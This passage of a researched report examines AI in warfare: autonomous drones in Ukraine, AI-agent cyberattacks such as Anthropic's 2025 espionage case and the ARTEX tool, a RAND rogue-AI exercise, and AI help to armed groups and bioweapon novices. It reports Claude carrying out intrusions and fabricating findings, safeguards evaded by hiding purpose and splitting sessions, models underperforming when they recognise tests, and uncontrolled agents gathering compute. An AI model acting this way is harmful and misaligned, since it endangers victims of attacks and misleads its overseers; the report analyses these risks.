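The best-known earlier case comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there. The panel reported that opponents of the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked his retreating forces in 2020 with larger drones and with loitering munitions such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which circle until they find a target. It wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

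The panel described what the Kargu-2 was programmed to do, but it published no evidence that any particular one had attacked in that mode and attributed no death to one. Many newspapers nevertheless took its report to mean that a machine had killed people on its own. STM, the manufacturer, has said that the drone cannot attack until an operator gives the order. The Libyan account came from a neutral body with little technical evidence. There is much more technical evidence for Zaporizhzhia, but one side in the war collected it.

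Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut in a mode called "Terminator". The quadcopters had no video link and were to attack anything they found in the area. Conventional drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. There is no footage of the attacks, and on an active front something else could have killed the men. If the account is accurate, these deaths came before the killing in Zaporizhzhia, though these victims were soldiers.

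According to New Scientist, the test was not repeated because Ukrainian rules effectively require a person to make the final decision to strike. But Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets by itself in Russian-annexed Crimea, Meduza reported.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Hundreds of drones launched at once are not a swarm if each follows its own route. The drones have to share at least their positions, what they have found and which target each is attacking, or several may hit the same truck.

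In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a system in which one large unmanned aircraft would manage up to ten small drones. The drones would exchange data continuously, swap tasks in flight and replace a lost leader. Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used the system in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers she interviewed had not seen it. By August 2025 industry observers were saying the company was heading for bankruptcy.

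The V2U uses a cruder method that may already work. Groups of six or seven fly at different heights with distinctive marks painted on their wings. The marks probably let each drone's camera recognise its neighbours, though Bondar stresses that this is an inference from images. If air defences hit one drone, the others scatter and regroup. In May 2025 seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together.

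These marks let drones share findings despite limited bandwidth. A drone's position and a target's coordinates fit into a short message, while live video takes a million bits or more every second. But any radio traffic gives an enemy something to detect and jam. Painted marks emit no radio signals, but they carry very little information and are useless in fog.

Onboard computing is the next constraint. The same small processor has to navigate, look for targets and watch the other drones, and a module costing a few hundred dollars can double the price of a Molniya, which initially cost about $300. Human attention is also a constraint. If ten drones each send one target a minute for approval, a single operator has six seconds for each decision. The operator can approve the whole group's attack in advance, but then the approval covers targets nobody has looked at.

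Public reports up to late 2026 describe small groups of drones in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. There is no public evidence that dozens of drones have divided up targets among themselves in combat. The group over Zaporizhzhia flew together, but no published evidence establishes that its drones coordinated.

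### Interceptors and other defensive uses

Defenders have at least as strong a reason to automate. The Zirka's camera can spot a drone from roughly a kilometre away. A jet drone flying at 500 km/h covers that distance in about seven seconds, and an interceptor that meets it head-on has even less time.

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced combat tests in the Kharkiv region of an interceptor that automates 95% of the work of shooting down Shahed drones. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* describes how the operator watches targets move in real time, selects one and gives the command. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. The ministry gave no success rate. Because the operator still chooses the target, this is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

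Ukraine has also moved some interceptor pilots away from the front. They now work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad, hundreds or thousands of kilometres from their drones, and more than ten manufacturers have built the necessary equipment into their interceptors, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina introduce controlul de la distanță al dronelor de interceptare*. This protects the pilots and keeps a person in control, but it relies on a link that jamming can cut. By Ukraine's count, interceptors of all kinds destroyed a record 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026.

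Fully automatic defences came earlier. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles without a further command. Like the Zirka, these defences work where there are few civilians, but they can hit their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter after the software misclassified both aircraft, killing three airmen.

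Drones have become the main way of holding a line. Any vehicle moving within about 20 km of the front is likely to be seen and hit, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September. AI could extend this by letting a drone wait beside a road. The journalist David Hambling suggested that such a drone could serve as a "long-range anti-tank mine" (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Like a mine, it would strike without anyone choosing the target, but unlike a mine, it could also pursue the wrong target.

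### Casualties and hit rates

Drones caused about 70% of Russian casualties in September 2026 (32,739 of 46,230 killed or severely wounded), according to Ukrainian official figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry says video confirms each drone hit. It also awards units points for verified hits. Units exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as possible. Russia publishes no comparable figures.

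A rough check gives the same share. Ukraine counts more than 320,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded by drones in 2026 (UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026)). That is about 70% of all Russian losses for the year, which a NATO official puts at 455,000 (Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026)). NATO's total may rely partly on Ukrainian data, which weakens this check. Neither figure shows how many of these drones used AI. In most attacks, a human still pilots the drone for most of the flight.

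The most quoted hit rates come from Bondar's March 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that manually flown drones hit their target 10 to 20% of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation 70 to 80%. She acknowledged that precision was not very high, and that a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius". She had previously advised the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025).

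The gain from AI depends a lot on the hit rate of manual drones. If that rate is 15%, an army needs about seven manual drones for each hit, compared with fewer than one and a half AI-guided drones at a 75% hit rate, a fivefold saving. But in 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that manual hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. At 40%, the saving is less than twofold. Skilled pilots facing light jamming may do better still, and the article Euromaidan Press relayed argued that human pilots remained superior. Nobody has published a comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without AI. A person had generally chosen the target in the attacks behind these figures, so they are weak evidence of how well drones select targets for themselves.

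### How target selection fails

The V2U's model recognises objects by shape, contrast and movement. A propane tank and a water tank can look similar by those measures, and the chance of a mistake grows with the area the drone searches. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 1% of the harmless objects it sees, its errors are independent, and it attacks the first match. The chance that it attacks a harmless object is about 5% if it passes five of them and 87% if it passes 200. Operators therefore have a good reason to send a drone to a particular petrol station instead of telling it to search a district.

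Snow, harvests and bombing also make stored terrain images out of date, and a drone that misjudges its position or height may hit something not on its target list. The wall in Zaporizhzhia is an example of what an error in the approach can do, whatever its cause.

CSIS found that AI could pick out decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and that the range at which it recognises targets had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat. But an enemy who learns what the model looks for can build decoys that match, so developers have to keep retraining it on fresh footage, which makes battlefield data valuable. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's battlefield data to train its own military AI.

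Drones running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, while human pilots make different ones. A decoy that fools one drone can therefore fool them all until somebody changes the software. The developers may take a long time to discover the problem, because a drone with no radio cannot send back what its camera saw. After the reported test near Bakhmut, the Ukrainians had to send other drones to learn what the first ten had hit. Ukrainian investigators obtained the unexploded Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, and may now know more about how that model fails than its developers do.

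## Cyberattacks carried out by AI agents

Breaking into a computer network takes a series of steps, and AI agents have now carried out most of them in real attacks. People usually still choose the victim and the goal, and the software then finds its own way in.

### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders begin with reconnaissance, looking for machines they can reach from the internet and for weaknesses in them. They use a weakness to get inside, then collect passwords and other credentials and try them on more machines until they control an account with wide powers (privileged access). After that, they pursue their goal, which may be copying files, hiding until later or causing damage.

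Much of the work in a cyberattack is trial and error. An attacker has to test hundreds of services, read the responses and try again, and most attempts fail. An AI agent can do this against many targets at once and at any hour. The table shows how people and software shared the work in a spying campaign that Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI system Claude, disclosed in November 2025.

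| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed services | Almost nothing |
| Getting in | Found a weakness, prepared the attack and carried it out | Approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
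| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company noticed in mid-September 2025, spent ten days tracing, and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached "a handful" of them.

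Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time in both. But Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

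Security researchers criticised the account when it came out. It names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as the addresses the attackers used, that would let other organisations look for the same intruders. It also does not explain how Anthropic concluded that China was behind the group. Anthropic could see only what happened inside its own product, and it has a commercial interest in that product looking powerful. Anthropic also had to correct an early claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

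Anthropic's basic account is still credible, because it had the logs and volunteered the unflattering detail that the AI invented some results. Its estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work is less certain, because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, and it depends on what counts as a piece of tactical work. Readers have to take the attribution to China on trust.

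### The warnings of late 2026

A year later, attackers no longer needed to build such a system. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, published ARTEX, a free tool for authorised network testing. It turns a goal typed in plain language into commands that AI agents carry out, and it works with models from many companies, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Li withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies.

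The FBI warned on 13 November that some intruders using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that the tool let people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted the alert. The security company CrowdStrike says a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). That would be far more than the earlier handful of successes among 30 targets that another company reported, though the two companies may count breaches differently.

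Other reported figures sound worse than they are. The alert links more than 2,250 organisations to the compromise of a cloud backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the figure refers to attempted sign-ins. The count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet includes panels that belong to researchers.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Victims suffered harm ranging from outages to compromised systems (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). NCSC officials also wrote that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all those they had seen. The tools are quick, cheap and exhaustive, but they are also noisy, which makes them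 easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Some of the rise may come from defenders noticing clumsy attacks that they would have missed if a careful person had made them.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning, saying that attackers using AI had targeted organisations around the world since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), it also gave no count of incidents and said that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. "Critical infrastructure" is a broad label that covers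 a police database as well as a power station. The warning is good evidence that AI-run intrusions have reached those sectors, but it does not show that anyone has used AI agents to cause a power cut.

### Spying, preparing and sabotage

A government may break into a rival's network to read the information on it. It may also gain access to a power grid, water utility or telephone network and leave that access unused, so that it can cause a failure in a future war. Causing the failure is sabotage.

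The 2025 campaign was spying. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies concluded that this was preparation for sabotage, partly because such networks hold little that a spy would want. China denied it. In December 2015 hackers sabotaged Ukraine's electricity supply by opening circuit breakers at three regional power companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Combs (2026) reported in *FBI working with private sector and US allies to respond* that hacks linked to Iran affected water systems in the United States during the 2026 war with Iran.

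The victim usually cannot tell espionage from preparation for sabotage, because every stage before the last is the same. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power companies had been inside their networks for months before they touched a breaker, and until then they had done only what a spy would do. A map of a control system is useful both to an analyst assessing a rival's grid and to an officer planning to break it. The intruder's government may not have decided which it intends, and one agency can use access that another obtained for intelligence to carry out sabotage a year later.

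Victims do not always know whether they are under attack. When outages hit Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control in November 2026, many people blamed hackers. According to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, the more likely cause was organisations rushing out updates to keep ahead of AI-assisted attacks.

In quiet times, a government that is unsure whether an intrusion is spying or preparation for an attack can remove the intruder, protest and perhaps break into the rival's networks in return. The uncertainty is more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose two states are close to war over an island, and one finds the other's software in the network that controls its ports. If this is spying, removing it quietly is enough. If it is preparation for an attack, the ports may stop working on the first day of the war, so the government has reason to mobilise or strike while they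 still function. An intruder that suspects it has been discovered must also use its access soon or lose it. This is a form of the security dilemma. The political scientist Ben Buchanan has argued that states also break into rivals' networks for defensive reasons, to learn what those rivals are planning, and that the rivals cannot tell these intrusions from offensive ones.

AI agents could escalate a conflict by accident, through mistakes that human hackers make less often. An agent with a broad goal may move from an office network into a control system because a password happened to work there, without anyone deciding that it should. It may also crash a fragile machine by testing it too hard. In the 2025 campaign people approved the important steps, which limits this risk, but each approval took only minutes and relied on reports that Claude sometimes made up.

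### Who did it?

Attribution means working out who is behind an attack. Investigators compare the attackers' software with software from earlier attacks, trace the servers the attackers rented, note their working hours and language mistakes, and ask who would want what was stolen. Intelligence agencies may also have evidence from spies or intercepted messages.

AI weakens several of these clues. Agents work around the clock and write fluently in many languages. Johnson reported that some hackers now have custom software built for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. Others share a tool. According to Freedom Bunker, Microsoft has traced ARTEX attacks both to a group that it considers aligned with the Chinese state and to criminals based in Cambodia. A tool's origin does not show the attacker's nationality, but politicians may assume that it does. The US Treasury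 secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in attacks that knocked out refrigeration in French supermarkets. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim.

Evidence from AI companies' records may become even scarcer. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign because the AI ran on the company's servers. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine leaves no such record with any company.

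Investigators tracing a cyberattack also have to consider that it may come from an AI agent that no government or gang controls. An agent could keep running after its operator lost control of it, or spread further than anyone intended. The Vanguard USA reported that Amazon's decoy systems recorded an ARTEX operation that used stolen keys to AI services to get the computing it needed to search for more keys. People evidently set up this operation, but an agent that nobody controlled would need to obtain computing in much the same way.

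All three explanations were possible well before AI agents. In June 2017 a program known as NotPetya locked computers across Ukraine and displayed a ransom demand, so it looked like crime. About eight months later, Britain and the United States said publicly that the Russian military had released it as sabotage. It had spread to companies around the world, apparently well beyond its target. Hackers have also planted false clues. Those who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated North Korean code, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

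In a case from late 2026, American officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. No agency has publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the allegation.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

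In 2025 RAND tested how officials might handle such doubts when the stakes are much higher. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

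The four groups had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The last group had 11 officials and no analysts, while the third had one official and 11 analysts.

In every run the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to quickly pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first turn would have made the right response much harder in the second. Fear of further attacks also pushed them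 towards more aggressive options.

They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

The exercise is useful evidence of how informed Americans reason about such an attack, but four short sessions cannot show how likely one is or how a real president would act. RAND deliberately chose the loss-of-control ending. Nobody played China, whereas a real Chinese government would have had a week to respond to an American mobilisation, offer help or deny involvement.

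### Do cyberattacks lead to armed force?

The historical record is more reassuring than the exercise. A 2014 study by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other from 2001 to 2011, and that the operations were mostly minor. Their 2018 book with Benjamin Jensen, *Cyber Strategy*, covers close to 200 operations between rivals. Few of these won any concession, and none is known to have set off a war. States that retaliated mostly did so with limited operations of their own.

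In experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Countries can also use hacking in place of force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. In 2026, Iran-linked hacking of American targets surged after the bombing of Iran had already begun. Israel bombed a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

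These findings are limited to operations that became public, almost none of which killed anyone, so they provide little evidence about an attack with 26 deaths. They also come from a period when skilled people had to run each operation.

A small risk of escalation can add up over many operations. If each operation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to armed conflict, 200 operations would carry about an 18% chance of at least one conflict, and 2,000 would carry about 86%. Two hundred operations without a war therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size. But the calculation assumes that every operation is equally dangerous and independent of the others, which is probably too pessimistic. Most of the additional attacks are attempts on poorly defended organisations, and governments may get used to them. The United States has responded to the autumn's breaches largely with technical warnings,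 even though officials suspect China.

The speed of an attack probably matters less than it seems to. A government does not have to respond within three hours to an intrusion that took three hours, and governments were able to wait even after NotPetya. Speed becomes dangerous when waiting is harmful, either because the attack is disabling systems the government needs to respond or because officials expect another wave within hours. Few such attacks are on record, and the evidence that governments show restraint is weakest for them.

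Restraint has also depended on governments deciding whether to retaliate. Cheap tools let more people attack a foreign power's networks. Combs reports that an executive order from President Trump now enables American security companies to fight back against hackers. A company that misidentifies the attacker could strike a foreign government's computers before any official in Washington has decided whom to blame.

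## Armed groups: cheap drones, hacking and biological weapons

Armed groups, like companies and criminals, can get cheap tools for attacking networks. Insurgents and terrorists usually have little money, few trained engineers and no laboratories. AI can replace some of the missing expertise, so it should help most where a lack of expertise is what holds a group back. How much that lack matters varies a great deal between drones, hacking and biological weapons.

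### Drones in Mali and Lebanon

Mali's military government and its Russian allies are fighting two armed groups, the al-Qaeda affiliate Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement in the north. ACLED, a project that counts political violence, recorded fewer than ten armed drone strikes by JNIM in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). On 25 April 2026 both groups attacked at the same time. The FLA retook the city of Kidal, while JNIM used drones to strike the airport at Sevaré and to guide its fighters on the ground, according to Africanews' *Al-Qaeda-linked armed group JNIM releases propaganda video of Mali attack* (2026).

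The Iran-backed group Hezbollah has about 100 drone operators in southern Lebanon. They launched 160 drones at Israeli forces in roughly two months from early March 2026, and 90 of these trailed a fibre-optic cable. The figures come from Israeli officials cited in Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026).

Accounts of these attacks describe remote piloting, and none documents AI guidance on board. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes first-person-view drones steered by a pilot, though its statement that a quadcopter in Mali "locks on to" a Russian vehicle might suggest guidance software. The cable on Hezbollah's drones carries video to the operator until impact.

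These groups have had little need for AI because the cable protects their drones from the jamming that pushed Ukraine and Russia towards onboard guidance. *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection* (Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann, 2026) quotes an Israeli military source who called the weapon "a low-tech system adapted for asymmetric warfare". Cables can tangle, though, and a group that wanted to strike beyond their reach would have more reason to use AI.

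An armed group might also want AI if it ran short of pilots. Experienced operators are the only real requirement for using fiber-optic drones, according to Defense News' *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026), although simulators shorten the training. Guidance software would help with steering but not with handling explosives. In February 2026, two members of the FLA, a Malian rebel group, died because they mishandled one of their own attack drones, according to rebel sources in Afrique-sur7's *Mali : une frappe de drone du FLA fait des morts* (2026).

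### Parts, training and copied software

Drone hardware is hard to control. Hezbollah's drones cost an estimated $300 to $400 each, and the group appears to make them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics. Nigeria strictly limits imports of civilian drones, yet in January 2026 jihadists attacked a military base in Borno state with several armed drones. A researcher quoted by La Nouvelle Tribune says the jihadists get their drones through smuggling networks.

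States can also provide training, which is harder to buy. An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*. CNN reported in September 2026 that about 15 Ukrainian specialists were working with the FLA. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting armed groups in Mali. Analysts think Russian expertise may have reached Hezbollah in Lebanon through Iran. Skills can also spread beyond the group a state meant to help. Denton (2026), in *Rebels Use Ukrainian Drone Tactics to Fight Russians in Mali*, found no evidence that Ukraine had aided JNIM, but JNIM fights alongside the FLA and could learn from it.

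Software spreads even more easily than drones, because a sponsor has to smuggle every drone across a border but has to deliver a guidance program only once. As the drones in Ukraine show, object-detection software can be free and simple guidance modules are cheap. Armed groups in Mali and Lebanon therefore probably go without AI guidance more because they don't need it than because they can't get it.

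A group may also try to write its own software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers. The cell gave several copies of Claude separate jobs, such as writing code, doing research and reviewing code, and built rocket guidance software around a phone-class computer. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic does not name an organisation, though the Houthi movement, which Iran supports, controls most of northern Yemen. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that work offline.

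The same report describes a small team of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, without an operator. The team tested the swarm only in simulation but loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. The freelancers were not an armed group, but their work shows how few people such a project now needs.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well AI models write guidance code for a simulated quadcopter, with 12 launches per trial and feedback after each. Code by the best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47%. Code by Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit them on 15% and 1.6%. Every model failed almost completely against camouflaged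 vehicles. For now, a group that can use only downloadable models would do better to copy guidance software that already works than to have one of those models write it.

According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers found that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. The finding does not show that the group's attacks have become deadlier.

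### Hacking without hackers

Hacking used to require much more expertise, but AI has removed much of that obstacle. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, criminals used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic's earlier report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. After studying 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic concluded that how well attackers organise the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

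One of the two main ways attackers get capable models is to download an open model and run it where no company can monitor it. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain them to comply. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has seen only limited progress in protecting open models, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

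The other way is to buy access to a closed model from a reseller. Resellers open accounts under false identities, or use keys stolen from businesses that pay for AI, and pass many customers' requests through them. The AI company sees one account where there may be a dozen users. One thief used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When Anthropic shut down a reseller platform in May 2026, the platform's operator was back within days. The platform also began using a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

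The attackers in these cases were spies, criminals and individual activists, so there is little evidence that insurgents or terrorists have gained the same abilities. The fear is that an armed group will use these tools to sabotage power or water supplies. Armed groups can get the tools, but causing physical damage is harder than stealing data because it requires knowledge of the particular equipment. The criminals who broke into one energy company claimed that they could control the current in customers' car chargers, but there is no sign that they did so. Armed groups also have less reason to learn how to shut down a fuel depot remotely if they can hit it with a $400 drone.

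### Biological weapons: the case of Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more money and scientific talent than almost any other terrorist group. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but these attacks caused no known deaths. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo's underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison, concluded in 2011 that the cult's rigid hierarchy helped it fund the weapons but distorted the work on them.

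Sceptics about AI and biological weapons see the same obstacles today. Laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and cannot easily put into words. A group also needs materials, equipment and members who can work together for years without anyone noticing. Few people want to kill at random, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that those who do rarely have the biological expertise. A contagious disease would also spread to a group's own supporters, especially in a war that had already damaged hospitals.

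Aum's history only partly supports the sceptics. The group released a harmless strain partly because it lacked knowledge, and good advice might have corrected the mistake. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mainly information from AI and still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use that information. On that view, a group like Aum has more to gain from AI than an isolated novice.

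### What tests of AI help have found

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, which is weaker than finding that the models do help. Developers have since become more worried. In 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged the model below its threshold for new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR, who examined the next version, asked for larger human trials and independent assessments.

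The results of controlled studies differ greatly depending on whether participants answer questions or do laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. AI alone often did better than novices using it. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28% and the latest models alone 55 to 61%, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times).

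*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half had AI and the internet, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and they generally got further through the intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

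The trial may be weaker support for the tacit-skill argument than it looks. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, which summarises an analysis of the participants' chats by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND. Better models would change little if the main problem was a lack of practical skill. But if bad advice was a large part of it, the barrier should fall as models improve, and those in the trial are now well over a year old.

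Government tests suggest that AI helps more. The AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable plans for recreating a virus, and its internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI's help. These findings are hard to reconcile with Hong's unless the tasks or the help differed greatly. Newer trials have not settled this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a small comparison with Kimi K3 that involved no laboratory work and had no statistically significant result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls the evidence "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", and warns that models may perform worse when they recognise a test.

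Recorded cases of misuse involve scientists rather than armed groups. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological work that worried it. All involved working scientists, several on state-funded research. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. There is no public evidence that an armed group has used AI to make a biological weapon.

### How armed groups can draw states into war

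An armed group can cause a large war without a catastrophic weapon if its attack leads one state to strike another. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing them, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two nuclear-armed states fought for four days.

A sponsor can face retaliation for what its client does, even when it had little control over it. In July 2024 Tuareg rebels killed 84 Russian mercenaries and 47 Malian soldiers. A spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence said that the rebels had received "all the necessary information they needed". Mali and Niger then broke off relations with Ukraine. The dispute stayed diplomatic, unsurprisingly, since Ukraine is about 5,000 km from Mali and already at war with Mali's main ally. The same remark about rebels in a neighbouring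 country could have had worse consequences.

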